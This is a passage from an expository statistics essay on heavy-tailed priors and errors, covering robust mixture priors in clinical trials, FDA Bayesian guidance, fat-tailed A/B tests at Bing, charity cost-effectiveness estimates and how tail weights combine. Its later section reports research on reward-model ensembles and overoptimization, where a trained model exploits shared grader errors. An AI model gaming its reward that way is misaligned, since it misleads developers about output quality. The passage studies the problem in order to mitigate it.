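Drug trials often have indirect evidence about the control group, the patients who receive a placebo or the standard treatment. Schmidli and Weber (2018) describe a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. A conventional design would give the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to another 24. But eight similar trials of other drugs had already recorded how such patients respond to a placebo. Using those records could reduce the number of new patients needed. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*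 that this would cut costs, shorten the trial and perhaps be more ethical.

A statistician can treat the placebo response in each trial as a draw from a common distribution, estimate how much the responses vary between trials, and predict the response in the next one. This prediction, called the meta-analytic-predictive prior, is wider when the responses in earlier trials varied more. It can still be badly wrong if the new trial differs from all the old ones, perhaps because routine care has improved.

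Schmidli and colleagues, who include O'Hagan, make the prior robust by mixing it with a vague component:

prior = w × (prediction from earlier trials) + (1 − w) × (vague distribution)

The weight w is the prior probability of the informative component. Bayes' theorem updates it by multiplying the odds w/(1 − w) by how many times more likely the new control data are under the informative component than under the vague one. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) lists this mixture prior among current methods and credits its heavier tails with limiting the harm from misleading historical data.

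A hypothetical trial shows how the weight shifts between the two components. Suppose patients' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and higher is better. Earlier controls averaged 50 and provide as much information as 100 patients, so the informative component is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 1. The vague component has the same mean but a standard deviation of 10, equivalent to information from one patient. Each component starts with a weight of 50%. The new trial has 50 controls, whose average has a standard error of 1.4.

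| Average of new controls | Weight on the earlier controls | Estimated control mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85% | 50.0 |
| 52 | 75% | 51.0 |
| 53 | 58% | 51.8 |
| 54 | 30% | 53.1 |
| 55 | 9% | 54.6 |
| 56 | 2% | 55.8 |
| 60 | Under 0.001% | 59.8 |

When the new controls also average 50, the weight on the old data rises only to 85%, because the vague component allows for that average too. As the new average rises, the weight falls, reaching one half at about 53.3. The old controls have the largest effect when the new average is around 53, where they pull the estimate 1.2 points below it. By 56, the trial relies almost entirely on its own controls. With the informative component alone, a new average of 60 would give an estimate of 53.3.

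### The weight means little without the width

Making the vague component too wide gives the old data too much weight. Suppose its standard deviation increases from 10 points to 10,000 while the prior weights stay at 50%. For new controls averaging 56, the weight on the old data then rises from 2% to 93%, and the estimate falls from 55.8 to 52.3. A distribution that wide gives almost no probability to the region around 56, so even a poor prediction from the old trials fits better. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. To avoid it, Schmidli and colleagues suggested a vague component with only as much information as a single patient, and this became the usual choice.

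Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* that the paradox arises only because people fix the weight first. In practice a statistician asks experts how confident they are that the old data are relevant, and turns high confidence into a weight of, say, 90%. But the same weight behaves very differently at different widths. In the example, a weight of 0.1% with a width of 10,000 points moves from the old data to the new at the same place as a weight of 50% with a width of 10.

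Ratta and colleagues would instead fix a large width for the vague component and ask clinicians which control average would leave them evenly divided on whether the old data apply. The answer determines the weight. Clinicians can answer that question from experience, whereas a weight of 0.1% would mean nothing to them. (The printed formula for the weight multiplies by the ratio of the vague component's width to the informative one's when it should divide, but the tabulated weights are correct.)

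The location of the vague component also matters. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) compared centring it on the old controls with centring it on the new ones. Centring it on the new controls prevents it from biasing the estimate, but uses the new data twice and more often produces a posterior with two peaks.

### False positives when the controls drift

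Underestimating the controls makes a useless drug look effective. Ratta and colleagues calculated how often this would happen in a trial with 150 treated patients and 50 controls, using the prior from the example above. They counted the trial as a success if the posterior probability that the drug beats the control exceeded 95%.

Without borrowing, the trial succeeds 5% of the time if the drug is useless and 60% of the time if it has a true effect of 3.1 points. If the new controls match the old ones, borrowing raises the 60% to 80% and reduces false positives. But if the new controls do moderately better than the old ones, the false positive rate can reach 16.8%.

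Changing the width of the vague component, with the weight adjusted to match, barely affects this peak.

| Weight on the earlier controls | Vague component is worth | Highest false positive rate, drift up to 50 points | Rate at a drift of 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 patient | 16.8% | 99% |
| 26% | 1/8 of a patient | 16.6% | 13% |
| 11% | 1/64 of a patient | 16.5% | 5.7% |

Ratta and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the usual choice fails almost completely. But no real trial would have a drift of 500 points, which is 50 times the standard deviation among patients. In a trial of this size, the practical danger is moderate drift that a statistician might overlook, and a wider vague component does not protect against it.

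The last column matters more in small trials, where borrowing is most attractive. Weru and colleagues studied a trial with 20 patients, no control group and a nominal false positive rate of 2.5%. If the earlier data are too favourable by two standard deviations, the trial discards them, but the one-patient component centred on them still raises the rate to about 6%. The rate keeps rising towards 100% as the gap grows.

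This happens because the vague component has a normal tail, so its pull keeps growing with the drift. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023), citing O'Hagan and Pericchi, calls the robust mixture a heavy-tailed prior. The mixture behaves like one over moderate distances, but a mixture of two normal distributions still has a normal tail.

Weru and colleagues therefore replaced the vague normal with a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The false positive rate at extreme drifts then returned to its nominal level, as they expected from Dawid's theorem with the roles of prior and error exchanged. In the 50-control example, with a drift of 50 points, the pull would be 1 point from the normal component but only 0.14 from such a t distribution. The change also slightly raised the false positive rate at moderate drifts and slowed computation, and the samplers sometimes failed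 to converge when the conflict was extreme.

A more basic criticism is that a trial can also gain power by accepting more false positives. Weru and colleagues compared borrowing with an ordinary test that had the same maximum false positive rate, in a trial with 20 patients in each group and 15 earlier controls. If the statistician knows that the drift is at most 0.1 standard deviations, borrowing adds at most 9.8 percentage points of power. If she can only rule out drifts above 0.5, it adds at most 0.8 points, and if she can't limit the drift, it adds none. Dynamic borrowing limits the damage from a bad prior, but its benefits depend on the old and new controls being similar.

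### What the FDA asks for

In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent recurrent *C. difficile* infection, after a phase 3 trial whose main analysis borrowed data from an earlier phase 2 trial. In January 2026 the agency published a nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which covers Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusions.

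The draft does not require every Bayesian trial to keep false positives at the conventional 2.5%. When a prior accurately summarises the earlier evidence, a company and the agency may agree to judge success by the posterior probability that the drug works. The draft also advises against using the rise in false positives to measure how much a trial borrows. It calls this philosophically inconsistent, because borrowing evidence of an effect assumes that the effect isn't zero. It adds that dynamic methods borrow less when the new results contradict the old ones, which reduces the rise in false positives.

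The mitigation appears to be only partial, since moderate drift more than tripled the false positive rate in Ratta and colleagues' trial. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely moderate drift is. When they averaged the false positive rate over the drifts that are plausible under the robust prior, the average stayed just below 5%. A regulator can therefore be content with the design if they trust the prior, but otherwise has reason to look at the peak false positive rate.

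The draft asks companies to address this doubt by simulating plausible degrees of conflict between prior and data, including the case where the drug has no effect, and by repeating the analysis with other reasonable priors. They must also explain which earlier studies they left out and why. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, interprets the draft as mainly demanding explicit justification, not merely permitting Bayesian methods.

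The draft briefly describes mixture priors, such as an informative component mixed with a noninformative one, as a simple way to borrow dynamically. It names the choice of weights as the main difficulty and says that a weight can be interpreted as the probability that a data source is applicable. Taken literally, that advice leads to Lindley's paradox, because assigning a 50% probability of relevance and making the noninformative component extremely wide amounts to trusting the old data almost completely. The draft gives no advice about that component's tail. The simulations it requests would reveal both problems, provided that the company simulates large enough conflicts between the old and new data.

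### Why the prior was the part to doubt

The heavy-tailed prior was defensible for the batters because the error in their averages was well understood. Official scorers count hits and at-bats almost perfectly, and the luck in 45 at-bats follows a binomial distribution with a known spread and no heavy tail. But Efron and Morris used the normal prior for ability for convenience, and years of baseball records had already shown that a few players were far better than the rest. If a long run of at-bats conflicted with the group average, the normal prior was more likely to be wrong than the binomial model.

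Clinical trials have a similar asymmetry by design. The average of 50 control patients has a nearly normal error even if individual scores are irregular, and random assignment makes these patients comparable with the treated ones. Controls from earlier trials were not randomized alongside the treated patients, so they may have been older or sicker, or their doctors may have measured the outcome differently. The FDA draft lists such differences among the reasons to question the relevance of earlier controls.

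That defence covers sampling error but not blunders. If a clinic entered its control patients' scores on the wrong scale, the same mixture would discard the earlier trials and base the estimate on the incorrect scores.

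## Results too good to believe: online experiments and charity estimates

Blunders like that do the most harm when people compare many results and act on the best one, because a blunder may be the reason it came out best. Internet companies face this problem when they test thousands of changes to a website, as do charity evaluators when they rank programmes by good done per dollar.

### The optimizer's curse

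People who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) illustrate this in *The Optimizer's Curse* with three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will be disappointed by that amount on average.

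The disappointment shrinks slowly as the options become easier to tell apart. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. At two standard deviations, these figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper reported average disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05 for these two cases, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* attributes those figures to an error in their simulation.

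The remedy is to choose by posterior means. A chooser who works out the posterior mean of every option from all the estimates, then picks the largest, has used only information that the posterior means already include. Learning which option she picked therefore tells her nothing more about its true value, and

E[true value of the chosen option] = E[posterior mean of the chosen option]

*Overcoming the winner's curse*, a study of product tests at Amazon, applies the same argument to features that the company launches only if they pass a threshold. The estimates remain correct on average after that selection if the company's prior is correct. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical model, in which the options share a common prior. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls publishing a similar analysis a year after theirs.

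The condition about the prior is hard to meet, because the best of a thousand estimates is an extreme value whose posterior mean depends on the tails.

### Fat tails at Bing

An A/B test shows one version of a web page to a random group of users and another to a second group, then compares how the groups behave. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues studied how Microsoft's search engine, Bing, should run and interpret such tests. Their 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, describes 1,466 experiments with an average of 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for.

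Most changes had almost no effect. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036%, but the largest effect was 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations from the average. Practitioners valued a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Azevedo and colleagues assumed that the sampling error was normal, which is reasonable for averages over millions of users, and that the true effects followed a t distribution. They estimated its degrees of freedom from the data. The draft gives 1.15 for the main measure, and their 2019 overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, uses 1.31. Either value gives the true effects infinite variance. Effects on two measures of long-run engagement had lighter tails, with estimates near 4 degrees of freedom.

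The next table shows estimates for four results with a typical standard error of 0.0224%, using the overview's t prior and a normal prior that roughly matches the mean and variance of the Bing data.

| Measured effect | Distance from zero in standard errors | Estimate, normal prior | Estimate, t prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 2.4 | 0.021% | 0.010% |
| 0.081% | 3.6 | 0.031% | 0.050% |
| 0.150% | 6.7 | 0.059% | 0.142% |
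| 1.525% | 68 | 0.606% | 1.524% |

The normal prior removes about 60% of every result. The t prior removes four-fifths of the first result, although most analysts would call it statistically significant, and almost none of the last. Under the t prior, about half of all ideas change the measure by less than 0.003%, so a modest result is probably noise. Normally distributed noise cannot produce a result 68 standard errors from zero, but a heavy-tailed distribution of true effects occasionally can.

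Azevedo and colleagues concluded from this that a company gains by testing more ideas on fewer users each if the tail index of true effects is below 3. Cutting the sample from 20 million users to 1 million makes the standard error about 4.5 times as large, which hides typical effects but not the rare huge ones. They calculated that the smaller test would still capture 75% of the larger test's value. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a version of the paper in which the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains.

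### Sampling noise and procedural error

The argument for believing huge results assumes that sampling noise is the only source of error. Cunningham compares two A/B tests, each accurate to within 1 percentage point. He finds a 2% effect very persuasive, but takes a 50% effect as a sign that someone probably misconfigured the experiment. He accepts that true effects have fat tails and that sampling noise is normally distributed, but he doubts the huge result because implementation errors have even fatter tails than true effects.

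The score in an experiment is then a sum of three parts:

U = V + S + P

Here the error X consists of sampling noise S and procedural error P. Sampling noise arises because chance decides which users land in which group. Procedural error includes mistakes in assigning users, recording what they do and analysing the results. The reported standard error measures only S, and only S reliably shrinks as the sample grows. The fault in Smith and Winkler's simulation was procedural, so a longer run would have reduced the noise in the results without correcting them.

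To compare the three parts, suppose that true effects follow a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1 percentage point, and that sampling noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 point. One experiment in 100 has a fault, which adds a Cauchy error with a scale of 10 points.

| Measured effect | Probability of a fault | Estimated true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
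| 5% | 4% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 32% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 76% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 96% | 2.2% |

Without the faults, the estimated true effect in the last row would be 49.9% under the same prior. A sample 100 times as large would barely change that row, because sampling noise is already an implausible explanation for a result of 50%.

### Twyman's law

Experimenters have a rule of thumb for such results called Twyman's law, after the market researcher Tony Twyman. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give it as "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". Their main example is a test that a website publicised under a headline about a 337% increase in conversions (visitors who did what the site wanted). In the test, 3 of 82 visitors converted with the old page and 12 of 75 with the new one. The three researchers had been involved in tens of thousands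 of tests and had never seen an improvement close to that size.

The result of that test could be false even if the test was run correctly. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that a test that small would detect a realistic improvement only about 3% of the time. Even if a third of all tested ideas work, a significant result from such a test is a false positive 63% of the time.

Sampling noise also appears to explain a published finding, from an experiment with 919 visits, that rounded buttons attract 55% more clicks than square ones. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three websites with about 7 million users in total and measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%. They attribute the discrepancy to the winner's curse, another name for the disappointment that follows from selecting on noisy results.

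Either a normal or a heavy-tailed prior is enough to reject the 55% estimate. Its standard error was about 26 percentage points, so a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 points would have reduced the estimate to about 0.3%. The heavy-tailed prior from Bing would also lead to rejection, because the estimate is only 2.1 standard errors from zero.

They disagree about results that sampling noise cannot explain. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, once tested rounded corners on its donation box and measured a 15% fall. Its staff found this implausible and consulted a statistician, who noticed that the two groups were unbalanced. A bug in assigning users or recording data had caused the treated share to drift between 50% and 100% during the test instead of staying at 50%.

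The group sizes matter because they provide evidence about P that doesn't depend on the measured effect. Another study in the rounded-buttons article should have split its audience evenly, but 65,495 views went to one version and 83,331 to the other. Under an even random split, a gap this large has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰. The advertising platform had not assigned users at random. Balanced groups don't rule out other faults. If a site redirects only the treated users, their page loads more slowly, which biases the test against the new version.

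In *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* (2023), Kohavi writes that he invoked Twyman's law many times when colleagues at Microsoft and Airbnb presented extreme results, and that probably nine times out of ten they found a problem that invalidated the result. Kohavi (2012) reports that several puzzling experiments at Microsoft each took weeks to months to analyse. Some surprising results are real, however. An automatic alert at Bing once flagged a jump in revenue, which would usually mean a bug, but the change being tested had raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States.

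The nine-in-ten figure is a recollection rather than a count, and it covers only results that someone found extreme. Cunningham's claim about tails requires the ratio of faults to real effects to keep rising as results get larger. Testing that would need counts of both at several sizes, which Kohavi doesn't give.

### Whose tail is it?

Kohavi's experience and the Bing estimates seem to conflict, although Alex Deng co-wrote both *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* and *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. Much of the apparent conflict arises because they describe different sets of experiments. Azevedo and colleagues excluded every experiment that showed signs of a fault, including unbalanced groups, before estimating the tail, while Kohavi describes extreme results that nobody had yet investigated.

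How far to believe an outlier at Bing depends on how good the checks are. Suppose that nine of every ten extreme results are faulty before checking. If the checks catch 90% of the faults, 0.9 faulty results remain for every real one, so an extreme result that passes is about as likely to be faulty as real. If they catch 99%, about 92% of the results that pass are real.

The experimental results show only the tail of the sum U, so the analyst has to decide whether that tail comes from the true effects or the error. Azevedo and colleagues could attribute it to true effects because they assumed that the error was normal. They note that if they didn't know the error distribution, they would need more data or assumptions to recover the distribution of true effects. They also warn that a few flukes among normally distributed effects could lead a researcher to wrongly conclude that the effects have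 fat tails.

One method estimates the tail index from only the 30 largest results, about 2% of the total, and gives 1.29 for the main measure. If undetected faults affected 1% of the experiments, they could account for half of those 30. The main estimate uses all the data but relies on a t distribution to describe the tail.

Splitting the data helps only with sampling noise. The 2019 overview describes a method by Coey and Cunningham that randomly divides each A/B test into two smaller tests and uses the result of one to predict the other. Sampling noise differs between the halves, so whatever they share looks like a true effect. But both halves run on the same software, so a bug can shift both results in the same direction, and the method would count that shift as part of the effect. Separating P from V requires checking the procedure or repeating the experiment without the same faults.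 Kohavi reports that the most extreme results he uses in his teaching replicated several times.

### Charities that look a thousand times better

Charity evaluators' estimates have the same three parts but use far less data. Evaluators typically estimate cost-effectiveness by multiplying several quantities, such as the cost of delivering a treatment and the number of deaths it prevents, some of which may be guesses.

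In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors shouldn't take charity estimates literally. He said the output of a formula with guessed inputs becomes an expected value only after someone combines it with a prior, and he thought people could rarely make this adjustment well with an explicit calculation. He didn't object to maximizing expected value itself. In the normal model, if the error has ten times the standard deviation of the true values, a Bayesian moves only about 1% of the way from the prior mean to the estimate.

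He added that the argument didn't need a normal distribution and would also work with a lognormal one. Suppose the logarithms of the true values and the errors are both normal, with the errors twice as spread out. An estimate that a charity is 1,000 times as good as the typical one then shrinks to a median of about 4 times as good. The discount is severe, but a higher estimate still always gives a higher median.

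GiveWell's follow-up to his argument recommended something different: require a minimum estimated cost-effectiveness, and above that pay more attention to the strength of the evidence than to the size of the estimate. This makes sense if larger estimates tend to be rougher. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of x has an error with standard deviation x. The posterior mean is then

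x/(1 + x²)

which is 0.5 for an estimate of 1 and 0.1 for an estimate of 10. Above 1, a higher estimate is worse news.

Eric Neyman, a theoretical computer scientist, examined the same problem with simulations in 2023. He imagined a government that runs trials of 2,000 health interventions whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The noise has standard deviation 1 in half of the trials and 3 in the other half. The interventions with the best scores nearly all come from the noisy trials. But a Bayesian keeps 50% of a score from a precise trial and only 10% from a noisy one, so the ten interventions she ranks highest almost certainly all come from the precise trials. Even if the interventions in the noisy trials are better by one standard deviation on average, the highest-scoring one has a posterior mean of about 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the highest-scoring one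 from the precise trials.

Neyman then supposed that the reader of the results doesn't know which trials were noisy. The posterior mean now peaks at 0.64 for a score of about 2.5, falls to 0.52 at about 4.5, and then rises again, because no trial can have noise with a standard deviation above 3. In his last model, the standard deviation has no upper limit and follows a lognormal distribution, with most values between 1 and 3. This model gives each trial its own variance, as de Finetti did for each measurement. The posterior mean peaks at 0.57 for a score of 2.8, then falls and doesn't rise again. A quality of 0.57 is at the 72nd percentile, so no score can raise an intervention's expected quality into the top quarter.

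### The reply from fat-tailed interventions

Neyman's conclusion depends on his assumption that quality is normally distributed. One reader replied that the quality of real interventions has a fat tail, with the best orders of magnitude better than the average. But the error in a randomized trial is nearly normal by the central limit theorem, and it shrinks as the trial grows. If the best intervention is 10 standard deviations above the mean, this error hardly affects its estimate. The argument for believing large results at Bing is the same.

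Neyman answered that the error may be normal once its standard deviation is known, but that people reading the study often don't know it. They can make a first guess from the sample size, but he thought most of the noise came from methodological choices and real-world circumstances that might not appear in the paper. The reader who objected was describing S, while Neyman's heavy tail came largely from P. Each can be right about their own part, but they still disagree about whether procedural errors or true differences between interventions have the heavier tail.

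Much of the evidence that charity quality is fat-tailed, with some charities orders of magnitude better than others, comes from cost-effectiveness estimates, which contain the errors in dispute. GiveWell found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid. Another reader pointed to more than 20,000 effects from the Cochrane database of medical trials and said that a Cauchy distribution fitted them very well. But those effects are measured in units of their own standard errors, so a modest effect in a huge trial counts as extreme. The fit therefore doesn't show that the effects themselves have a Cauchy tail. Like the Bing study, the analysis also attributes any variation that sampling noise can't explain to true effects.

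The evidence for heavy-tailed error in charity estimates is no better. Neyman assumed lognormal noise because that distribution is a natural choice for a positive quantity, not because he had measured the noise, and he suggested a power law might also be reasonable. The known errors show that large mistakes happen, but not how their frequency falls with size.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) objects to treating Bayesian adjustment as the solution to the optimizer's curse in philanthropy. The objection is strong here because a donor who uses the method must assume how heavy the tails of the prior and the error distribution are, though nobody has measured either. Those assumptions determine whether she ignores the highest estimates or acts on them.

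An analyst at Bing can postpone that choice by rerunning a doubtful experiment with corrected software, since the average experiment there lasted only 11 days. A charity evaluator may have only one trial of a programme, run years ago in a different country. She can still check the calculations for mistakes, as GiveWell did, and each input she confirms makes a procedural error a less likely explanation for a high estimate.

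## Several graders at once: how tail weights add up

An evaluator with five trials of the same programme is better placed, because a blunder in one trial need not recur in the others. If four trials show a small effect and the fifth shows a huge one, she can doubt the fifth, as de Finetti's analyst doubted 25.5. But all five may agree and conflict with her prior. Whether she should then abandon the prior depends on its tails, the tails of the five trials' error distributions, and whether the trials could have gone wrong for the same reason.

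O'Hagan worked out the case of independent sources in 1990. He defined a density as having credence c if, far from its centre, it stays within constant factors of 1/|x|^c. A Cauchy density has credence 2, a t density with d degrees of freedom has credence d + 1, and a normal density, which falls faster than any power, has infinite credence. Bayes' theorem multiplies the densities of independent sources, and multiplying powers adds their exponents, so sources that agree act like a single source whose credence is the sum of theirs. O'Hagan proved that if the sources form groups that move ever further apart, the posterior converges to the one based only on the group with the largest total credence.

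O'Hagan and Pericchi illustrate this with a prior of credence 9, such as a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom. Four agreeing Cauchy observations have a total credence of 8, so the posterior follows the prior. A fifth raises the total to 10, and the posterior then follows the observations.

Credence compares the powers and ignores the constants, which matter a great deal in this example. Suppose that the prior is centred on 0, that every distribution has its standard scale and that the four observations all equal u. For large u, the odds that the true value is near the observations are

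g(u) × ∫ f(x)⁴ dx / f(u)⁴ ≈ 4,400/u

At a distance of 100 units, the probability that the four observations are right is still 98%, and it falls to 50% only at about 4,400 units. As the distance grows without limit, the posterior mean levels off at about 4,400 instead of returning to zero. With five observations, the odds that they are right are about 3,800u, which favours them at every large distance. The totals of 8 and 9 correctly predict that the prior eventually outweighs four observations, but four are enough to outweigh the prior in any conflict that an analyst is likely to meet.

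### Errors in common

Adding credences is only valid if the errors are independent. Suppose instead that all the observations come from one instrument, and that the analyst doesn't know its error variance. In de Finetti's model each measurement had its own precision λ. If one λ applies to all n measurements, the same derivation gives each of them the weight

expected precision = (d + n)/(d + r₁² + … + rₙ²)

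where the r's are the distances from the true value. The errors then follow a multivariate t distribution, with joint density proportional to

(1 + (r₁² + … + rₙ²)/d)^(−(d + n)/2)

Since every measurement has the same weight, the analyst has to accept or reject them together. With d = 5, the outlier of 25.5 would reduce the weight of each of de Finetti's six measurements to about 0.02, and the estimate would be their plain average.

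Each extra measurement adds only 1 to the exponent if the measurements share a variance. A group of n agreeing measurements then has credence n + d, compared with n(d + 1) if their variances are separate.

Sharing an error is worse than sharing a variance. Suppose each score is

Uᵢ = V + C + Eᵢ

where C is an error common to all the graders and Eᵢ is grader i's own normal error. Averaging many scores removes the Eᵢ but leaves V + C. However many graders agree, the group has only the credence of C.

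| Agreeing observations, Cauchy errors | Credence, separate variances | Credence, one shared variance | Credence, one shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | 10 | 2 |

In the limit, it takes five observations with separate variances to outweigh the prior of credence 9, or nine that share a variance. No number of observations is enough if they share a Cauchy error.

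When all the distributions are normal, shared errors only reduce the graders' combined precision. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives the formula for m graders that each have error variance σ² and whose errors have correlation η:

combined precision = m/(σ²(1 + η(m − 1)))

If η is 0.5, five graders count as 1.67 independent ones, and no number of graders counts as more than 2. If one grader is right 84% of the time, the combined judgment of five independent graders is right 98.7% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined judgment of five graders is right 90% of the time, and adding more graders can raise that to at most 92%.

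### Ensembles of reward models

AI developers can use several reward models instead of one, in the hope that if one overrates an output, the others won't. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. For each of 46,000 prompts, the large model labelled which of two answers was better, and the researchers trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

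They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. To apply pressure, they generated up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. With all three rules, the large model's score for the chosen answer was about 30% higher than the average with a single small model. When they flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters, the improvement was about 75%. With these noisy labels, true quality still eventually fell when they used the mean, but not when they used either of the other two rules.

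The decline in true quality was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Tail theory suggests why the choice of rule could matter. Suppose the errors of five graders are independent and have tail index 2. Their mean also has tail index 2, because a single enormous error can make the mean enormous. The lowest error exceeds t only if all five do, so its tail probability is the product of the five tail probabilities and its tail index is 10. The median exceeds t only if at least three errors do, so its index is 6. If true values have tail index 4, selecting on the mean leads to catastrophic Goodhart, since 4 exceeds 2 by more than one, while selecting on the median or the lowest score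 keeps raising the true value.

Taking the lowest score thus adds tail indices much as Bayes' theorem adds credences, but a single grader that badly underrates a good output gives it a low combined score. The variance penalty has a similar fault. With five graders and the penalty weight of 0.5 that Coste and colleagues found best, a single error of x changes the combined score by 0.2x − 0.08x². Once x exceeds 2.5, the change is negative and grows in size as x increases, whereas a Bayesian who assumed heavy-tailed errors would eventually ignore that grader.

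None of these rules helps against a shared error. The lowest of the five scores still contains C, so if C has tail index 2, the error in that score does too. Shared errors were less likely in the experiment by Coste and colleagues than they are in practice. The labels came from the same large model that later judged the results, so apart from the random flips, they contained no bias for all five models to learn.

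In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much a shared origin matters among reward models, using human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the largest size on the Reddit summarization task, their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

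The similarity disappeared when the reward models were used to select outputs. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time on the two tasks with human preferences. Models with the same pretraining as the model that made the pick gave its picks higher scores than models with different pretraining did, so they also shared some of its errors. The same gap appeared with larger models.

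For the summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger reward model preferred the selected output to one from the original model.

| Grader | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

Sharing a pretrained model therefore reduced the ensemble's possible gain by more than half. Pretraining the members separately didn't remove the errors that came from their shared preference data. Reinforcement learning against an ensemble of separately pretrained models doubled the length of the summaries. On another task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, though lists made up only roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Every member had learned to score such features highly.

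The judges in these experiments can share the errors too. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues replaced it with a language model that had not seen the data, they found more cases in which quality fell as optimization continued.

Later work has made ensembles need less computation without making their members more independent. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three small scoring heads on one shared network and got about the same true quality as with three full reward models. This may mean that the three full models were less independent than one would expect of three separate models.

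In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about a language model optimized against the mean of n reward models with a KL penalty. If the reward models are independent draws whose errors average to zero, the true reward converges to what the developer would get by optimizing it directly, and the gap shrinks like 1/√n. If the draws share a bias, the result converges to what optimizing the biased average would produce.

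The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, which excludes heavy tails. The size of the bound still matters because the guarantee contains a factor that can be as large as exp(2R/λ)/λ, where R is the largest possible reward and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. For R = 5 and λ = 0.5, this is nearly a billion. When the penalty is weak, the 1/√n rate therefore guarantees little for an ensemble of practical size, although the worst case may be far from typical.

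### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

A developer might hope to detect errors by looking for outputs on which the graders disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, estimates the uncertainty of a reward from the spread among ten reward models built on one foundation. But subtracting the average score from grader i's score gives

Uᵢ − Ū = Eᵢ − Ē

V and C cancel, so the spread depends only on the graders' separate errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about AI judges in general, and adds that correlated judges provide more votes without proportionally more information.

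Correlations between the scores don't solve the problem either. If V, C and the Eᵢ are independent, the covariance of two graders' scores is the variance of V plus the variance of C, and the scores alone can't separate the two. Comparing two halves of an A/B test has the same limitation when one bug affects both. The developer needs some outputs whose quality she knows from another source, such as careful human review, including the extreme outputs that optimization produces.

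### When the scale is unknown

So far the analyst has known the scale of the errors. If she has to estimate it, a small group can prevail over a larger one. Consider m good measurements and k outliers that agree with one another, where all errors follow a t distribution with d degrees of freedom. If the scale is known, the two groups have credences m(d + 1) and k(d + 1), so the good measurements prevail for any d as long as outliers make up less than half of the total.

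With an unknown scale σ, each extreme outlier leaves a factor of σ^d in the likelihood, while each good measurement contributes at most a constant times 1/σ. If there are k outliers and m good measurements, and kd exceeds m, the product can grow without limit as σ increases, and the model treats all the measurements as imprecise. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) proves that, for linear regression, the t model is robust as long as the share of outliers is below 1/(d + 1). That limit is 20% for 4 degrees of freedom and about 9% for 10. A lighter tail gives each source more weight, but the model can then tolerate fewer outliers.

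Gagnon demonstrates the threshold with 20 points scattered around a line. With 10 degrees of freedom, a single point barely affects the estimated slope once he has moved it far enough away. When he moves three points together (15% of the data), the estimated slope climbs much as it does with normal errors.

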